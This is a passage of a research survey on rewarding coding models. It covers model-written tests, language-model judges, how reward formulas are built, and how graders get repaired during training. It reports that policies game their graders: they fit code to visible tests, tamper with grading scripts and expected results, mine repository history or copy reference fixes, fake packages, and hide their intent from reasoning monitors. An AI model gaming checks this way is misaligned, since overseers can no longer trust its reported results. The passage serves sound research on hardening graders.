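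*ATGen* (2025) also trains a test writer adversarially, then uses its tests to reward a coder. It found that using more than about ten of these tests to select programs brought little further gain, and attributes this to training the writer to produce a single revealing test. Another possibility is that later tests from the same writer mostly repeat earlier checks, in which case they lack the independence that CURE's guarantee requires.

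### How often the tests are wrong

Both methods above work on competition problems, where a test is an input and an output. Tests for a repository also have to import the right modules and call them correctly, and models often get this wrong.

In the repair experiment from *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests meant to block the wrong patches the audit had found. The audit inserted each test into the project's own test file and ran it on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Their bugs included wrong import paths and assertions that contradicted the function's documented behaviour.

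An LLM judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. In a separate run without the reference check, the judge reported that the new tests had repaired 7 of the 8 tasks known to accept wrong patches. Running the tests on the reference solution and the wrong patches confirmed only one repair. That gap is large, but eight tasks are too few for a precise error rate, and models from one family wrote the attacks, the tests and the verdicts.

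*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on a larger scale. A coding agent received an issue and wrote a test suite for it. The researchers then ran the suite on the broken code, the reference solution and patches that other agents had written. Across 619 tasks, the official tests classified 27,749 of these patches as correct and 54,830 as wrong.

| Test writer | Suites that pass the reference check | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Suites with every verdict correct |
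|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.9% | 80.5% | 44.6% | 3.9% |

The 9.21% is the best score among 12 agent configurations, though the audit cites it as if it applied to model-written suites in general. The measure is also very demanding. A suite must fail on the broken code, pass on the reference solution and classify every patch correctly, and an average task has about 134 patches. A suite with an independent 99% chance of classifying each patch correctly would get all 134 right only 26% of the time. Lu and colleagues had also removed tasks that most test writers found easy.

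The other columns better show how the suites would work as a training reward. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected half of the right patches on average, which means that many correct solutions would have received no reward. Rejecting so many patches may also make the suites look better at detecting wrong ones than they are, since a suite that fails everything rejects every wrong patch. On the tasks from DeepSWE, the same model's suites rejected 96.8% of wrong patches but accepted only 34.3% of right ones.

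### The check against the reference solution

The usual safeguard is to run each generated test on the reference solution and discard the test if it fails. This catches impossible expected outputs, faulty imports and many misunderstandings of the task, regardless of the test writer's skill. Developers usually also require the test to fail on the broken code.

A test can pass this check and still accept wrong patches. In the audit's runs with the reference check, every confirmed mistake by the judge involved a test that passed on both the reference solution and the wrong patch. In *SWEPatchTest*, about 367 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 619 test suites passed the check, but only 57 of those (16%) classified every patch correctly.

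One of these suites tested fixes for a bug in the web server Caddy, which crashed when a setting called `default_bind` listed several addresses. The suite failed on the broken code and passed on the reference solution, but it rejected only 66.2% of the wrong patches and accepted only 49.1% of the right ones. It didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, and it required an error for an empty setting, which they don't. The issue didn't specify either behaviour, so some of the disagreement may come from the official tests being too strict or too loose.

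The check also depends on the quality of the reference solution. If the reference returns names in alphabetical order and the task doesn't ask for that, a test that requires alphabetical order passes the check but rejects correct programs that return the names in a different order. In 15 of the SWE-smith cases from the audit, the trained patch followed the written issue more closely than the reference did. Such a reference could fail a correct test of the issue, and the check would then discard the test.

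A developer who has a known wrong patch as well as a reference can use a stronger check, which requires the test to pass on the reference and fail on the wrong patch. With this rule, the audit obtained verified tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith training data. So models can write useful tests even if many of their first drafts fail, as long as the drafts are run and the failures discarded. Each test is only guaranteed to block the one wrong patch it was checked against, though.

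New software may have no accepted solution to run. A developer could ask a model to write one, but that solution might contain the same mistakes as the tests. CURE trains without reference solutions because it has ground-truth tests, so it still depends on an outside source of correct answers. Without reference solutions or ground-truth tests, the developer can run many programs against many tests and trust the majority. This works only if *μ* is positive, which is hard to know without trusted labels.

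### Whether the tester and the policy share blind spots

A frozen test stays the same whether a model or a person wrote it, so the author doesn't matter if all we need is a fixed grader. Tests written by people also have gaps.

Who writes the tests affects which wrong programs they accept. A model may fail to test the cases it finds hard, and a policy built from the same model may get those cases wrong. In a hypothetical example, 20% of a model's date functions mishandle the year 1900, and 20% of its test suites omit that year. If these failures are independent, 4% of attempts contain the bug and escape detection. If they always occur together, 20% do, which is five times as many even though the tests are equally complete.

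The reference check wouldn't fix this. If the tester wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, the reference fails its test and the developer discards the test. The wrong test then can't fail correct programs, but no test covers the year 1900.

In the CURE experiments, one model wrote both the programs and the tests, so the results give some evidence on shared mistakes. If the model often made the same mistake in both roles, its wrong programs would often produce the output its wrong tests expected. This happened in only 9.1% of cases with CURE's reward and 14.7% with the simpler one. Identical mistakes therefore seem fairly uncommon on these problems, though some of these matches may well be shared errors. Wang and colleagues warn that such matches are more likely when a task is ambiguous or has only two possible answers. These figures also don't cover shared omissions, where the model's tests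 leave out an input that its programs get wrong.

Lee and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that a model's tests may miss mistakes in its own programs. When untrained Qwen3-14B wrote tests to choose among its own programs, accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, whereas tests from the much smaller Qwen3-4B raised it by 2.7. But GPT-4o's tests raised accuracy on the same programs by only 0.8 points, even though GPT-4o comes from a different company. Qwen3-14B's tests did better than Qwen3-4B's when measured by the share of official tests that the selected program passed. The 1.8-point gap in accuracy may also be partly due to chance.

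There is somewhat better evidence that testing and programming rely on similar skills. Lu and colleagues trained one version of a model on examples of bug fixing and another on examples of both bug fixing and test writing. Adding the test-writing examples raised the share of test suites with every verdict correct from 1.3% to 3.9%, and the model's bug-fixing score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.5% to 71.8%. Part of the improvement may be due to the larger amount of training data, and the experiment didn't check whether the model fails at both tasks on the same cases. But if both tasks depend on the same knowledge, a model that lacks it would probably write the bug and also omit the test that would catch it.

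The *SWEPatchTest* collection contains patches from several model families and test suites written by some of the same models. Researchers could use it to check whether GPT-written suites miss more of the wrong patches by GPT models than equally subtle ones by Claude models, and then do the reverse with Claude-written suites. If each family's tests were worse at catching its own mistakes, developers should choose a test writer from a different family than the policy; otherwise, they could choose the most skilled one available.

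## Language-model judges inside coding rewards

Even when a language model writes a test, the result still comes from running code. Some developers also let a language model's opinion of the submitted work count towards the reward. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, did this for a model it released in October 2025, and Teo, Jha and colleagues explain why in *Introducing SWE-1.5*. If only tests produce the reward, the model has no incentive to write good code, and it tends to produce bloated code with needless error handling, often called "AI slop".

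Cognition's training environments have three kinds of grader. Tests check correctness, rubrics (written lists of criteria) cover code quality and approach, and an agent with a web browser tries out the finished product. Many environments use all three. Cognition also had experts try to circumvent the graders. It didn't publish the formula that combines the graders' scores, which determines whether a judge can only withhold reward or can also grant it.

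### Ways to combine tests and a judge

Let *T* be 1 if a patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise, and let *J* be the judge's score, from 0 to 1. A judge can enter the reward in at least four ways:

| Role of the judge | Reward | Can a failing patch earn anything? | What happens if the policy learns to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on tasks before training | *T*, on the tasks the judge kept | No | Nothing, since the judge never reads an attempt |
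| Veto on passing attempts | *T* if *J* reaches a threshold, otherwise 0 | No | Wrong patches that pass the tests keep their reward |
| Term in a weighted sum | *wT* + (1 − *w*)*J* | Yes, up to 1 − *w* | Wrong patches can earn more than right ones |
| Whole score | *J* | Yes, up to 1 | Wrong patches can earn more than right ones, even if they fail the tests |

If the reward is 0.7*T* + 0.3*J*, where *T* is the test score and *J* is the judge's score, a wrong patch that passes the tests and impresses the judge (*J* = 0.9) gets 0.7 + 0.27 = 0.97. A correct but plain patch (*J* = 0.4) gets 0.7 + 0.12 = 0.82. With tests alone, both would get 1, so adding the judge makes the wrong patch score higher than the correct one.

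This changes the outcome for the earlier idealised policy, which started with 30% of its programs right and 3% wrong but passing. When it trained on tests alone, the share of passing programs that were wrong stayed the same. If all its wrong passes are impressive and all its right ones are plain, the odds of a wrong pass against a right one now grow by a factor of *e*^(0.15*η*) per step, where *η* is the step size. With *η* = 1, half of the passing programs are wrong after about 15 steps. If the judge had preferred the right patches by the same margin, those odds would have shrunk at the same rate. The important measure is therefore the judge's accuracy on patches that pass, since the tests already identify the ones that fail.

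A failing patch can outrank a passing one only if the test's weight, *w*, is below one half, because a failing patch gets at most 1 − *w* and a passing one gets at least *w*. With *w* = 0.4, a failing patch that scores 0.9 with the judge gets 0.54, while a passing patch that scores 0.1 gets 0.46. With *w* = 0.7, no failing patch can get more than 0.3.

A veto is safer because the judge can only withhold reward. Suppose it rejects 80% of the wrong passes and 10% of the right ones. The same policy is then rewarded for right patches on 27% of attempts and wrong patches on 0.6%, a bad share of 2.2%. If the policy learns to get every wrong pass past the judge, the bad share rises to 10%, about what it was with tests alone. A veto makes the bad share worse than with tests alone only when it rejects right patches more often than wrong ones. If it rejected half of the right passes and none of the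 wrong ones, the bad share would be 16.7%. This could happen if the judge is biased toward elaborate code and the right fix is short.

Some rewards combine a veto with a sum. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes Posterior-GRPO, which adds a learned score for the model's reasoning only when the code passes the tests. A wrong program that passes could still score higher than a correct one. The Qwen team's behaviour monitor is closer to a veto, since it penalises attempts that look up the fix.

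### Judges that choose the tasks

The judge has the least influence when it only selects tasks. *The Verification Horizon* describes such a filter, which the Qwen team built for its repository tasks. An agent enters the task's container, reads files, runs commands and decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. It can find, for example, an instruction that depends on a private Slack conversation, or tests that expect a typing error from the original project.

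The team compared the judge's answers with human labels using F1, a score that combines false alarms and misses and reaches 100 when there are none. Depending on the model and prompt, the judge scored about 91 to 95 on whether the instruction was clear, and 75.0 to 81.2 on whether the tests matched it. The second question is harder because the judge has to work out from the source code what the tests check. The best version, which could also read the accepted fix, had a precision of 76%. If that figure refers to the tasks it approved, about a quarter of those tasks had tests that didn't match the instruction.

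Training on the filtered tasks improved an internal Qwen model on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it often solved. This could become a problem as policies improve. If a developer drops the tasks that a stronger policy solves easily and keeps the ones it always fails, a larger share of the remaining tasks will have bad tests.

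*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese open model, describes more than 10,000 repository environments graded by ordinary fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Language models filtered the issues, and one wrote the functions that extract from the test logs which tests passed. A mistake in such a function could turn a failure into a pass even if the tests were perfect. But persuasive wording from the policy has no effect on a log parser or a test, and the parser stays the same unless somebody regenerates it.

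### When the judge decides the ranking

GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group, so the judge's share of the training signal depends on how much the test results vary between attempts. A weight of 0.3 does not necessarily make that share 30%.

Suppose all 16 attempts at a task pass, and the judge gives half of them 0.8 and half 0.9. With the same weighted sum, their rewards are 0.94 and 0.97. The mean is 0.955 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so the advantages are −1 and +1. A group in which half the attempts passed and half failed, all with the same judge score, would have the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the judge's small weight, so a 0.1 difference in judge score affects the policy update as much as the difference between passing and failing.

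Cursor avoided this when it trained Composer 2, its coding model from March 2026. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when every attempt is equally correct. Without the division, the judge would still decide the ranking in the example, but the advantages would be ±0.015, about one twenty-third of the ±0.35 in the group where half the attempts failed.

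Groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails are common, making up more than half of the groups in the ordinary runs by Zhu and colleagues. If the researchers had added a judge's score to the reward, that score alone would have determined how the attempts in these groups ranked.

The judge's influence also changes as the policy improves. Suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to the test results. The judge then accounts for 3% of the variance in reward when half the attempts pass, 13% when 95% pass and 43% when 99% pass. Even if the developer changed neither the tests nor the formula, differences in reward would shift from depending mostly on the tests towards depending largely on the judge. This is one way a policy could outpace a test suite without finding any new flaws in it.

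The same thing happens when very few attempts pass. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) split the total reward during training into its parts. The part from running the code stayed low and noisy, while the total rose, mostly because the researchers added terms such as static checks, which examine code without running it. A judge's score could have the same effect, though the added terms in the study weren't necessarily judges. If 5% of attempts pass throughout and the average judge score rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the average reward rises from 0.125 to 0.305 under the weights of 0.7 for tests and 0.3 for the judge, although the policy is no better at passing the tests. The study still found that the extra terms helped stabilise training early on, when the tests give little feedback.

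### SWE-RM, a learned score added to the tests

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes a sum of this kind in detail. The researchers, from the Qwen team and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, trained a reward model to read the full record of an agent's work and answer YES if the agent had resolved the issue or NO if it hadn't. The score *s* is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so if the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO 0.2, *s* is 0.75.

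During reinforcement learning, they added this score to a number based on the outcome:

| Outcome | Reward | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| The patch resolves the issue, according to the tests | 1 + *s* | 1 to 2 |
| The agent finishes but the patch fails | *s* | 0 to 1 |
| The agent doesn't finish | −0.5 + *s* | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The tests and the reward model have equal weight here, so a failing patch can at most tie with a passing one. However, an unfinished attempt can score higher than a finished one that fails. For example, an unfinished attempt with *s* = 0.9 gets 0.4, while a finished, failing attempt with *s* = 0.2 gets 0.2.

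Combining the reward model with tests worked better than using either alone. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on both reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when trained on tests alone. It also gained 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks. With the reward model alone, the policy improved faster at first but less later on, and its final results on those four benchmarks were close to those from tests alone.

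A judge that selects patches well may still be a bad source of reward. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of a reward model that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. One led to steady progress in reinforcement learning, and the other made training collapse. The second was worse at separating successes from failures overall, and it was poorly *calibrated*, meaning that its scores didn't match how often the patches were right. A policy trained on a poorly calibrated reward model scored 21.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 33.3% for one trained with tests alone.

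The 3-point gain is progress on SWE-bench Verified, but it's weak evidence that the reward model catches the tests' mistakes. The benchmark also grades with tests, so some of the extra patches that passed could be wrong. Shum and colleagues labelled the training examples by running fail-to-pass tests, so the reward model was trained to output YES for any wrong patch that passed. It may still catch some of these patches if the same kind of mistake fails the tests on many other tasks. The reported accuracy doesn't show whether it does. The model ranks a random passing attempt above a random failing one about 75% to 78% of the time, but this doesn't measure how well it separates correct patches from wrong ones when both pass.

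### Rubrics that replace the tests

Another approach has one model write the criteria and a second one apply them. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, an agent explores the repository and writes a checklist for the task. The criteria cover the scope of the edits, the requirements in the issue, integrity (for example, not weakening tests) and whether the code would probably run properly. Each has a weight from 1 to 3. A judge then marks every criterion as met or not met without running the patch. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If the weights add up to 6, a patch that misses only one criterion of weight 1 scores 5/6, or 0.83.

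They used these scores only to select patches, not to train a policy. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B wrote 16 patches and the rubric picked one. The chosen patch passed the official tests on 54.2% of tasks, compared with 39.6% for a random choice, 49.0% for selection with agent-written tests, and 65.6% for a perfect choice. The paper leaves reinforcement learning to future work and warns that it would bring reward hacking and a policy that keeps changing. A shorter account from that March, *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), still lists it as a next step. Given what happened to the two versions of SWE-RM, we can't infer from good selection results how well the rubrics would work as a reward.

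The rubric scores agree with the tests fairly well. A random passing patch scores higher than a random failing one 88.6% of the time. The disagreements are more useful, since a judge that always agreed with the tests would add nothing to them. One patch was meant to stop the plotting library Matplotlib from crashing when an object called a renderer was missing. It just returned a dummy box of zero size in that case. The patch passed every test but got a low rubric score.

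When a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7, 54% of the rubric's objections were substantive, such as a missed root cause or an unhandled edge case. The other 46% were of little use, and some required details that a correct fix didn't need. Used as a veto, these rubrics might therefore reject some wrong patches but also quite a few right ones. The 54% figure is itself uncertain because GPT-5 classified the objections after also grading the patches, so it was partly reviewing its own verdicts.

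Once written, the checklist is as fixed as a test suite, and the verdicts are nearly repeatable. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 grade each criterion five times, it gave the same answer every time on 98% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model still decides whether the patch meets each criterion, so the agent has some room to persuade it. To limit this, the judge reads the final patch and not the agent's reasoning, which earlier work had found can unduly sway a verdict. SWE-RM instead reads the agent's full record, so a policy trained against it has more text with which to influence the score.

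A model's skill seems to matter more for writing the checklists than for applying them. With checklists by the strongest models, about 54% of the selected patches passed, compared with about 43% for checklists by Qwen3-32B. Replacing the GPT-5 judge with the smaller GPT-5-mini lowered the result by less than two points, which is within the margin of error. However, the policy that produced these patches hadn't been trained to get high scores from the judge, and a weak judge might do much worse against one that had.

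### Judges that operate the program

A large part of building a web page is getting it to look and respond well, and ordinary tests cover little of that. The Qwen team used a judge's score as the reward for these tasks. Its first judge was static, meaning it read the source code and screenshots and marked a checklist of about 26 criteria.

This judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual head-to-head comparisons. Ties may explain part of the low agreement, but it is still worrying for training because reinforcement learning depends on comparing individual attempts.

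When the team trained a policy against static judges, the policy wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. The team then built a judge that operates the page. A model first plans a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form. A server carries them out in a real browser and records the results. The judge then checks the source code and frames from the recording against the criteria. Training against this judge kept code length stable.

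The stable length shows that the new judge resisted one known exploit, but the policy may have found others that don't make the code longer. Some independent evidence suggests that the judge is useful. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on attempts the judge had picked as the best of four raised the model's score on a human-rated benchmark from 78 to 84. That experiment again used the judge only for selection, without the pressure of reinforcement learning.

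If a button should open a menu, a static judge has to predict from the code whether it will, so code that merely looks right can earn credit. A judge that runs the page can click the button and see whether the menu opens, and comments in the source code don't change the result. On this point, the third premise, that a policy cannot persuade a grader that runs code however skilled it is, applies to the judge almost as well as to a test.

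The rest of the judgement can still be wrong. If the planned actions click the button only once and it breaks on the second click, the judge misses the bug, just as a test suite misses a date function's failure on 29 February if it never tests that date. The planner also chooses its actions partly from information about the page, which the policy built, so a policy could in principle learn to build pages that steer the planner away from the parts that don't work. The judge also still has to decide whether a layout is good, and running the page gives it more to look at but no right answer to check against.

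An agent that can run code also doesn't necessarily do so. *The Verification Horizon* describes an evaluator that inspects, runs and scores whole projects built from scratch. The first versions often only read the code. When the team told the evaluator to run tests, it mostly checked single functions and gave good scores to projects that were broken as a whole. It sometimes repaired the policy's bugs before grading, or argued that a failing test didn't matter. It also ran tests already in the repository instead of writing its own, which would be especially dangerous in training because the policy could write the tests that grade it.

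More detailed instructions helped the evaluator up to a point. The team had it choose among up to four versions of each project and checked its choices against the original projects' tests. The evaluator picked the best version 57.9% of the time with the first set of instructions the team measured and 67.4% with the fourth, but only 59.6% with a fifth, still more detailed set. With the fourth set, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 70.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%, so the evaluator's own ability also matters.

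The team used this evaluator to select training data, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model fine-tuned on 9,139 examples that the evaluator had approved scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random sample of the same size. Training on all 19,050 examples gave 24.8, so the evaluator's selection helped, but less than roughly doubling the amount of data.

### What developers disclose

Even fairly detailed reports make it hard to tell how common these mixtures are. *Composer 2 Technical Report* states that the reward depends on correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, with additional rewards for coding style and communication. Cursor added some of these additional rewards during training when it noticed odd behaviour, such as long stretches of reasoning in code comments. The report doesn't explain how Cursor scores style, which could involve a judge, a set of rules or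 both.

*GLM-5* describes a training stage covering maths, science, code and tool use in which "judge models or evaluation systems" produced pass-or-fail rewards, but it doesn't specify which of them graded the code. For general conversation, it reports combining rules with models that output only a score and language models that write an evaluation. It describes the score-only models as easier to hack than the language models.

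Shum and colleagues say Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 were trained with feedback from running code, and they describe their own work as the first to add a reward model to reinforcement learning for software agents. But Cognition had announced two months earlier that it was using rubrics in its training environments. Companies may well have used such rewards for some time before anyone published a paper on them.

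Most closed laboratories don't publish their coding rewards, so we don't know how often they combine tests with a judge's score. Even if a laboratory says it trained its model with tests, the tests could be the whole reward or one term in a sum. To work out how much a stronger policy could gain from higher judge scores, an outsider would need the reward formula, the weight of each term and the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same test result.

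## Graders repaired during and between training runs

When developers catch a policy exploiting a grader, they usually change the grader, so the first premise, that the grader is a fixed program, holds at most between repairs.

### The repair cycle

The cycle starts when a policy comes across an exploit that earns the reward. Training makes the exploit more common until someone notices. The developer then changes the grader and either resumes the run or starts a new one.

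Noticing an exploit may be the hardest step, because average reward rises both when an exploit spreads and when the policy gets better at programming. Poolside's team discovered that its model was reading leaked project history because one benchmark score had jumped and the others hadn't. If the exploit had raised every score a little, the team might have mistaken it for progress.

A developer can repair the tests, the environment or the reward formula. Better tests shrink the set of accepted programs. Blocking network access does not change which programs are accepted, but it makes some of them harder to obtain. A penalty in the reward formula lowers the reward for attempts that pass in a forbidden way, even if the final patch is correct.

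If developers change the grader only between runs, each policy trains against a fixed grader and can exploit any remaining flaw for the whole run. If they change it during a run, as Cursor did when it added rewards to Composer 2's training, they can respond before an unwanted behavior becomes common. But the same code patch may then earn different rewards at different times, so a falling reward curve could mean either a worse policy or a stricter grader.

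### Qwen's behaviour monitor

*The Verification Horizon* gives a detailed account of repair during training. The Qwen team had already hardened its environments. It had removed every commit later than the target pull request from the repositories, and it had closed the network for tasks that didn't need it. The team then ran an automated review of attempts by an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, looking for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour:

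| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 59.99% |
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Tampering with the grading scripts | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
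| Retrieving solution artefacts | 4.32% | 72.34% |

Attempts that involved the first five behaviours passed less often than average. The team takes this as a sign that hardening had removed much of the benefit of these behaviours. Alternatively, the model may tamper with tests mainly when it is already failing.

Attempts that retrieved solution artefacts (material containing the answer) had a pass rate 12 points above average. They made up only about 5% of all passes, but training reinforces behaviour that passes more often. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since a fix that is easy to find online may also be easy to write.

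The team then added a monitor to the reward. It records the commands, network accesses and file edits in each attempt and compares them with a list of patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or querying a commit hash. If an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the monitor lowers its reward.

The list grew during training. After each training interval, the team sampled recent attempts, favouring those that had passed or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent searched them for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the list before the next round. So this grader changed during the run, and the changes depended partly on a language model's ability to recognise a shortcut.

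The team evaluated the models on three benchmarks. A *clean* pass is one that doesn't trigger the monitor. Each cell gives the result without the monitor, then with it, and the last column is the sum of the two before it:

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Passes by monitored shortcuts | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
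| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

If the team had looked only at test results, the monitor would have seemed to make the model worse by almost 8 points. But about 42% of the passes without the monitor came from monitored shortcuts, compared with fewer than 1% with it.

The 0.56% is not an independent measure of illegitimate passes, because the monitor that defines a clean pass also defines the patterns the policy was trained to avoid. It is a lower bound, since any shortcut missing from the monitor's list counts as a clean pass. The team could have checked the figure by rerunning the trained model in a sealed environment, as Cursor did with its benchmarks, or by having people read a sample of the clean passes.

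The rise in clean passes probably also overstates how much better the model became at programming. An attempt that used a shortcut counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the task honestly, as Opus 4.8 apparently could on most such tasks in Cursor's test. The unmonitored Qwen model might likewise have scored much higher than 40% without access to shortcuts.

### The run without the monitor

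The comparison run shows what can happen if nobody repairs the grader. The team trained Qwen-Turbo on the tests alone and used the monitor only to measure the model's behaviour. The test pass rate could keep rising even as more of the passes came from shortcuts the monitor tracked. Late in training, clean performance dropped sharply, which did not happen in the monitored run.

The run is close to an example of a model outpacing its grader. Unlike the `run_tests()` experiment, it had no planted loophole. It also involved an agent working on repositories, a setting that Zhang's flat error rates on short functions do not cover.

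The run shows that more training can increase exploitation of a frozen grader, but it doesn't isolate the effect of greater programming skill. The policy may have stayed equally good at programming and switched to shortcuts on tasks it could already solve, which would also make clean performance fall. The run is also one company's experiment on its own model.

### What other laboratories report

OpenAI had described a similar problem in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a reasoning model in training had learned tricks that worked across many coding environments. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before all the tests had run. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught far more hacks when it read the reasoning the stronger model wrote before acting than when it looked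 only at the stronger model's actions.

They then tried to repair the grader by making the monitor's verdict part of the reward. This helped with a little training, but with too much, the policy kept hacking and stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. Qwen's monitor watches commands and network traffic, which are harder to disguise than written reasoning, but this result is still a good reason to want an independent check on the 0.56% figure.

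A model may also keep misbehaving after a late repair to its grader. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model knowledge of some hacks and trained it in coding environments from the company's production training. The model learned to hack and began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Preventing the hacks prevented this wider misbehavior. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable there also prevented it, although the model still hacked. This second remedy doesn't change the tests or the environment, so the grader remains as exploitable as before.

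Cognition has experts attack its graders, a practice it calls "reward hardening", so it can repair some holes before any policy has learned to use them. It can only repair the holes that the experts find, and it hasn't published how many they found or how many its policy found later.

### Repairing benchmarks by hand

Most public records of large-scale grader repair are about benchmarks. Maintainers repair a benchmark to make its scores accurate, and may do so once per release, whereas a training grader has to withstand a policy that adjusts to it at every step. But the two often use the same kinds of tasks and tests, so benchmark repairs show which defects people can find and how much work it takes to find them.

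In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a revision of all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Automated audits flagged 200 tasks in the last round, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging those flags. When an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task had to solve the task from the new text alone.

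Most of these repairs dealt with false negatives, where a correct solution fails the tests. By the paper's categories, 357 of the 391 repaired tasks had defects of this kind. For example, one task asked for a program that lists installed applications. The instruction led agents to report "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample", so the engineers added the missing rule to the instruction.

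Engineers did much less to repair weak tests. They did not write new tests, so they discarded 33 of the 34 tasks with weak tests and repaired the other by adding a single check. This did little to reduce the number of wrong programs that the remaining tests accept.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* attacked the new version and found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. It used Claude Sonnet 5.5, which made two attempts at each task, one without the tests and one with them. One patch replaced a program for rewriting search queries with a table of 16 tested queries. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments in the tests. On another 35 tasks, the audit couldn't determine whether passing patches were correct. The audit didn't attack the old version in the same way, so we don't know whether the repair made the benchmark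 easier or harder to hack.

The repairs to the environment led to something like a chain of exploits. In an earlier check with an open network, a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 solved tasks, and it still solved only 237 of them when Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub. They then closed the network except for the connection to the model. Some agents that couldn't download a software package made a fake one in their sandbox, and the tests accepted it. Dan and colleagues then began applying each patch to a fresh copy of the environment, without the fake packages. An agent could still put a fake library inside the patch, so they look for those in a separate audit.

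Each step blocked a class of exploits, and agents responded to one repair with a new trick. But this was an evaluation, so nobody was training the agents to find new ones. They may just have been trying to finish a task that needed the missing package.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, went through human review, automated audits and exploit testing before its release. Within months, its issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of defects. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found problems in 28 tasks and released the repairs as version 2.1. In 57% of these tasks, the instruction did not match the tests. For example, one test required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, a requirement missing from the instruction.

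In 43% of the 28 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. This is a separate problem for the first premise, because a test that nobody edits can still give a different result on the same program if it depends on something outside the developer's control. Pinning package versions avoids this, and training environments could do the same.

Buchanan and colleagues report that accuracy rose by over 10 points after the repairs. That is probably the largest gain, because their line of best fit across 19 agents gives about 5 points for an agent that scored 70% before. The ranking of agents hardly changed. The audit that attacked SWE-Bench Pro V2 also found four false positives among 142 replayed attempts from the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard, and the repairs in version 2.1 fix none of them.

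### Repairing graders with models

Two hours of an engineer's time per task may be affordable for a benchmark with a few hundred tasks, but not for a training set with many thousands. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the repair with three agents:

1. A hacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the grader to reject the exploit.
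3. A solver tries the task honestly, and the system undoes the change if the solver no longer passes.

The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the grading code, which a policy normally can't. This access is meant to let a weak model find exploits that a stronger one might find without it.

They tested it on KernelBench, where a model writes programs for graphics chips and earns more reward the faster they run. One hacker found the reference program in memory and made it do extra work, so its own program seemed 93,862 times faster. Repairs by Gemini 3 Flash cut the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with publicly known exploits from 62% to 0%.

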